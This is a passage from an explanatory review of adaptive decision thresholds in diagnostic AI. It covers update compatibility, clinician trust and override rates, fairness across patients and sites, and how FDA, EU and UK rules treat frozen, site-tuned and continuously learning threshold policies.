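An update that makes an AI more accurate can still reduce a worker's earnings. Suppose accepting correct advice earns the worker 4 cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16. The old AI fails on 20 objects in every 100. The worker recognises those 20 and accepts the AI's advice on the other 80, which earns $3.20. The new AI fails on only 15 objects, but 10 of them are among the 80 on which the worker trusts it. Until the worker notices, the same strategy earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, or $1.20. Workers in the experiment saw the result of every choice immediately and recovered after a while. Clinicians may wait months for a diagnosis, so they would probably take longer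 to recover.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. For classifiers that predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and unpaid loans, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The updates were drastic, increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000.

A threshold change can raise accuracy and still do harm. When the clinic raises its threshold from 10% to 30%, accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%. Of the 900 patients who were labeled correctly before, 887 still are, so compatibility is 98.6%. But the other 13 are all sick patients whom the clinic now misses. A hospital should look at compatibility among sick patients alone, which is only 86%.

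A single change to a fixed threshold affects only patients who score between the old value and the new one, but a learned policy that sets thresholds from 64 internal numbers can change labels without any pattern that a clinician could recognise. The full version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, by Bansal and colleagues, found that workers learned an AI's weak spots more easily when a few features defined those weak spots and the errors were not random.

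### What radiologists did at different thresholds

Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, gave six radiologists the same chest X-ray software with two thresholds, one optimized for sensitivity and the other for specificity, without telling them which was in use. The researchers know of no earlier study of this kind. For fluid around the lungs, 82% of the software's positive results were correct in the sensitive mode and 92% in the specific mode.

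For nodules and other opacities, the software's threshold made very little difference to the radiologists' specificity, although the researchers conclude that it influenced them. The software's own specificity was 39.0% in the sensitive mode and 54.7% in the specific mode, and the radiologists who used it reached 52.3% and 57.3%. But in each session the same radiologists had first read the same X-rays without help, and their specificity already differed, at 54.8% and 59.1%. Seeing the software's output then lowered it by 2.5 points in the sensitive mode and 1.8 in the specific mode. The similar effect in both modes is mildly reassuring, although radiologists who have just made up their own minds may be harder to sway than those who see the software's label first.

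Human reviewers seem to correct an AI's false alarms much more often than its misses. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a workflow in which people check an AI's readings of retinal photographs. For age-related macular degeneration, they corrected 64% to 94% of the false alarms, depending on the readers, but only 3% to 30% of the misses. A hospital that raises a threshold therefore can't count on its staff to find the additional patients the AI misses.

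Lowering a threshold may also achieve less than expected if clinicians discount the extra alarms. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software with a sensitivity of 81.7% for a bowel obstruction in children. Three radiologists had a sensitivity of 49.7% without the software and 47.6% with it, while their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%. They apparently used the software to rule the condition out and gave little weight to its alarms. In the skin cancer study by Barata and colleagues, however, dermatologists recognised many more melanomas with the agent's output.

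### Whether fewer overrides mean better decisions

Developers often treat a low override rate, the share of AI suggestions that clinicians reject, as a sign of success. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report that a threshold which adapts to each case cut overrides from 87.6% to 33.3%, but no clinician took part in the study. A language model proposed diagnoses for 6,689 old cardiovascular cases, a formula scored each proposal, and the researchers counted a proposal as "overridden" if its score fell below a threshold. They reduced overrides by adjusting the formula and thresholds, and could have eliminated them by setting the threshold to zero.

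The score combines the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the recorded one, and the length of the answer. The threshold is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.70, and is lowest when the model rates its own reasoning as clear. For such a case, the formula is

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

Suppose the model is confident (0.9), its answer has the preferred length (1.0), and its diagnosis barely resembles the recorded one (0.2). The score is 0.71, so the system accepts a diagnosis that is probably wrong. The formula would not work for a new patient, because nobody has recorded the diagnosis yet. Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted diagnoses were correct. They acknowledge that the model rated its own transparency and plan to compare their override rates with physicians' rates.

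Even a real fall in overrides would be hard to interpret. Suppose software is wrong about 20 of 100 patients and clinicians reverse 10 of its decisions. The override rate is 10% whichever decisions they reverse, but 10 patients are left with wrong decisions if all the reversed decisions were wrong, and 30 if all of them were right.

Reader studies have found that clinicians can trust AI too little or too much. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of AI for retinal disease, trainees who disagreed with the AI's first choice changed their decision 75.4% of the time, and experts 42.6%. Among the decisions that participants left unchanged, 19.5% were errors the AI could have corrected and 3.5% were cases where they rightly resisted a wrong suggestion, so more deference would have helped them. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision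 Making* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with a rate of 23.9% for trust in incorrect output and 4.6% for distrust of correct output.

Clinicians may also agree with the software for reasons unrelated to the patient. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), the psychologist Grayson Baird says that radiologists have an incentive not to contradict AI, because a court may hold the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. An agent that learned from their agreement would therefore learn partly from their fear of liability. Researchers should instead count how many of the software's errors clinicians corrected and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly changed.

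### Equal risk, unequal decisions

Suppose two patients each have a 15% risk. One comes on Monday, when the threshold is 10%, and gets a scan. The other comes on Tuesday, when the threshold is 20%, and is sent home without one. The hospital can explain the difference if Tuesday's scanner appointments went to sicker people, but it has no good explanation if the agent was testing a random change to the threshold, or if the threshold carried over from an unrelated patient.

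Arbitrary variation also harms patients as a group. If the clinic sees 1,000 patients at a threshold of 5% and another 1,000 at 30%, it misses 29 sick patients and raises 177 false alarms. With a constant threshold of 10%, it would miss 20 sick patients and raise 180 false alarms.

But one threshold for everybody can be unfair too. If a classifier gives one group scores that are half their actual risk, a shared threshold of 10% flags members of that group only when their risk reaches 20%. Blum and colleagues report that the shared threshold in the Swiss mammography study failed to flag 16 cancers found at screening, 12 of them in women examined on Philips machines. Differences in harm can justify different thresholds even when the scores are right. The threshold is usually 9% when a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but it rises to 17% for a patient who bleeds easily and would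 suffer twice the usual harm from a needless biopsy.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, argue that the debate about learning systems has focused on change over time and neglected differences between sites. If every hospital's copy learns from local patients, the copies diverge. A doctor who works at two hospitals may get different answers for identical patients, and one hospital's copy may stop improving while the others get better. Developers could prevent this by training all copies on data from every site, using methods that keep the records at each hospital. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that the resulting model might work well only for the largest group of patients, or for nobody.

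Each hospital can set its own threshold, or all sites can share one. Small hospitals have few confirmed cases from which to set their own, but a shared threshold works less well for patients at some sites.

### Updates that users cannot see

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls it "update opacity" when even experts can't say why a new version of a model gives a different output for the same input. Ordinary explanation tools don't help, because they describe only the current version. Clinicians then have to decide whether the new output is an improvement, and may assume the latest version is best.

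One objection is that this applies a double standard, because doctors and medical guidelines also change their positions, often without everybody knowing why. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble in those cases too, as they did when advice on protective equipment kept shifting early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A colleague can also answer questions about a change of mind, and a small update to a model can alter its behaviour drastically and affect far more patients than one colleague's change of mind would.

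The reply is convincing for a learned policy but much less so for a fixed threshold that staff change by hand. If a patient scores 12% and the hospital has raised its threshold from 10% to 15%, anyone can see why the label changed. Accuracy figures don't measure this advantage of the static baseline.

### What to show clinicians

Software could display four things with each label:

| Information | What it tells the clinician | Limitation |
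|---|---|---|
| Risk score | This patient's risk, whatever the threshold | Misleading if calibration has drifted |
| Threshold applied | How close the decision was | Doesn't explain why an agent chose it |
| Last change | Whether past experience still applies | Of little use if the threshold differs for every patient |
| Current predictive values | What positive and negative results are worth now | Need recent diagnoses or calibrated scores |

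Confirmed diagnoses may arrive too slowly to keep the predictive values current. If the scores are calibrated, the software can calculate the positive predictive value immediately, because that value equals the average score of patients at or above the threshold.

Error rates can also matter in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with mock jurors in which both a radiologist and an AI had missed a brain bleed. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. In the clinic, that rate ranges from 1 in 130 to 1 in 40 depending on the threshold, which is another reason to log the threshold for each patient.

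Giving clinicians more information doesn't always help them. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that list what has changed, but notes that they add to clinicians' mental load and become impractical if updates come every other day. *Not someone, but something* (2025) cites a study in which clinicians wanted to see how uncertain a model was rather than more detailed explanations.

Examples may work better than statistics. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a reinforcement-learning agent in a simple computer game and then decided whether to accept its updated policy. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people decided correctly 42.0% of the time if they saw both versions play the board they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they saw a board on which the versions' scores differed most. A hospital could similarly show clinicians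 past patients whom the old and new policies label differently, along with those patients' diagnoses. However, the participants were not clinicians, and they knew exactly what each outcome in the game was worth.

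## How medical device rules treat a changing threshold

A regulator examines a diagnostic device before sale and expects patients to get the device it examined. Whether a device with a changing threshold meets that expectation depends on its design. A frozen policy keeps the same rule, a site-tuned threshold is a single number for each hospital that people may reset within an approved range, and an online agent keeps revising its rule. Existing law can handle the frozen policy and, with some preparation, the site-tuned threshold. It permits the online agent in principle, but nobody has settled how a manufacturer would show that one is safe.

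### From locked algorithms to change plans

In the United States, most diagnostic software reaches the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk go through the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA).

Under the regulation quoted by the FDA, the maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) must submit a new one before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Raising the clinic's threshold from 10% to 30% changes only one number in the software, but it would surely require a new 510(k) because it more than doubles the number of missed patients.

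That rule burdens makers who want to update their devices often. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which distinguished adaptive algorithms from locked ones, also proposed that makers describe future changes in advance so that the agency could review them along with the device. Congress made this law in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement. For a device with premarket approval, the exemption applies only if the device remains safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes.

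The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and a plan is optional. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that makers without a plan can still submit each significant change separately.

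### The three parts of a plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) begins with a Description of Modifications, which lists the changes the maker plans. The Modification Protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the Impact Assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA advises makers to propose only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and to stay within the device's intended use.

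The maker then has to follow the plan exactly. If a new threshold fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to an unrelated cause, it must record the failure and keep the old threshold. If the maker departs from the protocol, the FDA may treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which would make it illegal to sell.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), gives a hypothetical example of ventilator software. The maker retrains the software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and therefore needs a new submission. The same would presumably apply to a maker whose protocol called for testing thresholds against CT-confirmed diagnoses but who used clinicians' agreement because it was available sooner.

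The plan must also state whether people or software will implement each change. Under the 2024 text, the FDA will consider plans for changes that are "implemented automatically". The agency suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". If changes will differ between hospitals or patients, the maker should explain "what local factors or conditions warrant a local change".

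The August 2025 version still covers both kinds of change, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). In the webinar, FDA staff urged makers to consult the agency before submitting a plan that contains either. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a PCCP is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

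### The three designs before the FDA

The FDA does not appear to have published any guidance specifically on threshold agents. Applied to the three designs, its general rules suggest the following:

| Design | What the maker shows before sale | Changes that need new review | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Accuracy of the classifier and policy together | Retraining the policy or widening its limits, unless a plan covers it | How to treat thresholds that carry over between patients |
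| Site-tuned threshold | Acceptable accuracy across the range, and a sound way to choose within it | A threshold outside the range, or one chosen by another method | How much evidence each hospital must supply |
| Online agent | Accuracy of the first version, and evidence that learning stays safe within fixed limits | Wider limits, or learning from a different kind of outcome | How to test a version that lasts for one patient |

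A company that already sells a classifier with one fixed threshold would probably need a new 510(k) to add a frozen policy, because the policy changes which patients test positive.

A frozen policy is harder to classify if its thresholds carry over from one patient to the next, as they might in the stroke system of Abdulkareem and colleagues. Identical recordings could then get different labels, so the system appears adaptive under the 2019 definition, unless the FDA counts the stored threshold as part of the input. A maker can avoid the question by resetting the thresholds after each patient.

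A site-tuned threshold may not need a PCCP. If the original submission contains evidence for the whole range of thresholds, and the instructions tell hospitals how to choose one, a hospital that changes the setting is arguably using the device as authorised. The maker needs a plan for changes the submission doesn't cover, such as extending the range when a new scanner comes into use.

Proving that a range is safe takes less testing than it might seem. Suppose that thresholds in the clinic with 1,000 patients may vary between 5% and 15%, and that its scores follow the same bell curves as before:

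| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 15% | 86% | 93% |

Raising the threshold never increases sensitivity or decreases specificity, so every setting in the range has a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 84%. The maker can establish both figures by testing only the lowest and highest thresholds.

The same floor holds for a frozen policy or an online agent that must stay within the range. Whatever it learns, patients who score 15% or more always test positive, and patients below 5% always test negative. This is a strong argument for the guardrails the FDA suggests, because the maker can measure the worst case before the agent learns anything.

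In the worst case, an agent that chose badly for everybody could still have the lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity at once, with 14 misses and 145 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, that is equivalent to 285 false alarms, compared with 190 for the fixed threshold of 10%. Limiting the range to between 8% and 12% would reduce the worst case to about 220, but would also leave the agent less room to improve results. Calibration drift can also make the worst case worse, even if every threshold stays within the range.

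### Where online learning strains the guidance

The FDA expects makers to test each modified device against both the original and the latest version, which also guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance that can build up over a series of small changes. At a clinic that sees 40 patients a day, an agent that updates after every patient would produce 40 versions a day. The maker could ask the FDA to accept evidence about the learning method instead of testing each version. Letting the agent learn in the background and releasing a few tested versions a year fits the guidance much better, but the deployed policy would then stay fixed between releases instead of updating online.

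The FDA expects a device's labelling to describe the version in use, including any changes specific to a site, and many devices need a new identifier for each new version. The 2024 guidance allows for devices that adapt continuously but does not explain what counts as a version of one. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) suggests that makers consider how they will update labelling when software changes automatically.

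Exploration by random threshold moves is an experiment on patients, and US law requires FDA permission, called an investigational device exemption, for some device studies. At the webinar, a member of an ethics review board asked whether studies carried out under a PCCP would need one.

Aneesh Deoras of the FDA answered that it would depend on the device. He expected most such studies to pose no significant risk, and thought that a change serious enough to need an exemption probably wouldn't be eligible for a PCCP. Random changes to a threshold that determines who gets an urgent brain scan could well be that serious. Deoras was answering a live question, so his reply suggests how the agency thinks but isn't a rule.

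### A sample plan for a site-tuned threshold

A plan for the clinic's classifier, with a standard threshold of 10%, might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | One threshold per hospital, between 5% and 15%. The classifier, its inputs and its intended use stay the same. A named person approves each change, at most once a quarter, and only after a new scanner or a measured loss of calibration. |
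| Protocol: data | Consecutive patients from that hospital, with definitive diagnoses, including a random sample of those below the threshold. Different patients for choosing the threshold and for testing it. |
| Protocol: retuning | A written formula that counts one miss as ten false alarms. |
| Protocol: testing | Sensitivity and specificity each no more than five points below the original device's. Comparison with the current threshold, and separate results by age group and scanner. |
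| Protocol: release | A new version number, a notice with the old and new predictive values, continued monitoring, and a tested way to restore the previous threshold. |
| Impact Assessment | Expected misses and false alarms at both ends of the range, the effect of different thresholds at neighbouring hospitals, and the combined effect if the maker also retrains the classifier. |

The list of permitted reasons leaves out a rise in the number of alarms, which may simply mean that more patients are sick.

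Testing is the hardest part to do locally. A hospital that finds 180 of 200 verified sick patients can rule out a true sensitivity below about 85% at the usual 95% confidence level. That just meets the requirement. If it finds 18 of 20, it can rule out only values below 68%. A hospital with four sick patients a day needs 50 days to collect 200, if it verifies every one. A small hospital might need more than a year. It could pool its data with hospitals that use the same scanner, but only if the plan already allows it.

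The FDA's closest example is hypothetical software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. Its maker plans to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If a retrained model meets these criteria, the maker can release it without a new submission. In the same example, the maker finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability requires a new submission because the plan did not cover it. Similarly, a plan for retuning a threshold in patients with symptoms would not let the maker lower the threshold and sell the software for screening healthy people.

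*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in retraining. The maker also had to confirm that it was not inferior to the earlier version in subgroups. Fibresolve is a locked device that people retrained and tested between releases, so it is a precedent for periodic retuning but not for learning during use.

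Makers must also document each change through their quality system, the procedures they use to control design and production. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard.

### Few devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*). Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the 43 and described a protocol for 83%. Eglovitch (2026) reports these figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* and quotes the researchers as saying that manufacturers may be missing an opportunity and that the barriers to using PCCPs have not yet been identified.

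*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, counts 37 AI devices with a PCCP, 34 of them in radiology. This is fewer than Dabek and colleagues found, despite the later cut-off. Inconsistent records may partly explain the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the conflict by hand. Both counts should therefore be treated as approximate.

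In the preprint, most planned changes in radiology were retraining, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. No public summary described continuous monitoring or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, since makers can withhold trade secrets from the summaries, but a hospital can't check them. No authorised device appears to learn continuously from patients during use.

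A recent clearance fits this pattern. GE HealthCare (2026) announced on 4 June that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy planning, together with a PCCP. The company expects to use the plan to add models for more parts of the body and more types of scan. The announcement describes new models and enhancements delivered by the company, and nothing in it suggests that the software learns at the hospital.

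The FDA is also reconsidering its approach to generative AI. On 18 August, it issued a discussion paper inviting comments on topics that include monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). The FDA is only seeking views, and on a different kind of software, so the paper doesn't change the rules for a threshold policy.

### European Union

In the EU, a diagnostic device falls under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or its counterpart for laboratory tests, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI. Most diagnostic software needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale, and this makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The maker has to satisfy both the device rules and the AI Act, but can do so in a single assessment, according to MDCG 2025-6, the EU's guidance on how the laws fit together.

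The maker of a device with a frozen policy has to show that the classifier and policy together are safe and perform as claimed. The AI Act adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Its special provisions for systems that keep learning do not apply, because a frozen policy no longer learns. Retraining the policy would change the device, and the maker would have to assess that change and in many cases submit it to the notified body.

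Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the maker defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exemption is written for systems that continue to learn, so it suits an online agent better than a threshold that people reset. Tuning a threshold for each site can probably still be exempt if the maker foresaw it in the first assessment, because Article 3(23) counts only unforeseen changes as substantial modifications.

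Article 15(4) also requires the maker of an online agent to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. Selective labels create this risk for a threshold agent. To comply, the maker would probably have to show that the hospital tests some patients below the threshold or corrects for the missing diagnoses in some other way. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers bias in makers' data but does not address feedback loops as directly.

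The EU route is harder to predict than the American one for two reasons. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a maker must define future changes. Stating that the threshold will stay between 5% and 15% might be enough, or the notified body might also ask for the formula, the data and the pass marks. The paper adds that the MDR has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification and manages changes mainly through notified bodies and quality systems. A retuned threshold that needs no new assessment under the AI Act could therefore still need a notified body's approval under the MDR.

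The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. Makers need to check the amended text before planning around Article 15(4) or 43(4), but the MDR's requirements apply in any case.

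### United Kingdom and the shared principles

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), included work on adaptive devices in its 2022 programme for software and AI. The work was called Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one when every plank has been replaced. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and it should cover the device's whole life.

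A site-tuned threshold can meet these principles fairly easily, because the change is bounded to one number in a stated range and staff can see its value. An online agent's threshold can be bounded too, but the rule that sets it may depend on thousands of weights, so the maker would find it much harder to tell users what had changed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) interprets transparency as giving users clear information on performance before and after each change, with a record of every version.

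The principles are not law, and they do not give a maker the exemption from review that section 515C provides in the United States. For a frozen policy, the maker must show that the device meets the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and retraining the policy means reassessing the device. For the other two designs, the maker can use the principles to prepare a plan, but must still find out which changes the MHRA or the body that certified the device wants to review. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. For those, a retuned threshold must stay within the European certificate, so the uncertainties of the EU route also apply.

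### Whether to approve versions, plans or institutions

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) describe the "update problem" of whether a regulator that has found an algorithm safe should authorise only that version or let the algorithm keep learning. They argue that this choice gets too much attention, and that it matters more whether the software remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. Even a locked version can fail to do either when its surroundings change. They therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment than on plans for future changes.

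The experience of London's breast screening services supports the first half of this argument, because their program was locked and still recalled far too many women. An online agent may also fail to meet the demand that similar patients be treated similarly, because it may update between one patient and the next.

Monitoring can't replace advance testing, however, because confirmed diagnoses may come too late to prevent harm.

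Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) defend change plans in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*. They argue that regulators still apply rules from a time when devices changed slowly, and that these rules require extensive new documentation and validation for every major update. This is a major problem for a model that learns in nearly real time, though a minor one for a model retrained occasionally. They welcome the FDA's approach and call on the EU to explain in detail how change protocols would work there. Gaps in the AI Act suggest that the EU has only partly done so.

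For thresholds, the two positions can be combined, because a plan can both require monitoring and state in advance what result would bring back the old threshold. Public summaries don't include drift triggers, which suggests that current practice is weakest on this point, as far as outsiders can tell.

A newer dispute concerns classifiers that hospitals build for their own use and can retune on their own patients. Rules designed for companies that sell devices fit this software poorly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and three experts who spoke to the publication supported him. EU law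 already has a separate route for devices that hospitals make for their own use, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs.

Lighter regulation is easier to justify for a site-tuned threshold than for an online agent. A hospital knows its own scanners, staffing and patients, and can choose a sensible threshold for them. This local knowledge helps much less with an online agent, because a single hospital has fewer confirmed diagnoses than a company that collects data from many hospitals, so it is less able to notice when the agent has learned something wrong.
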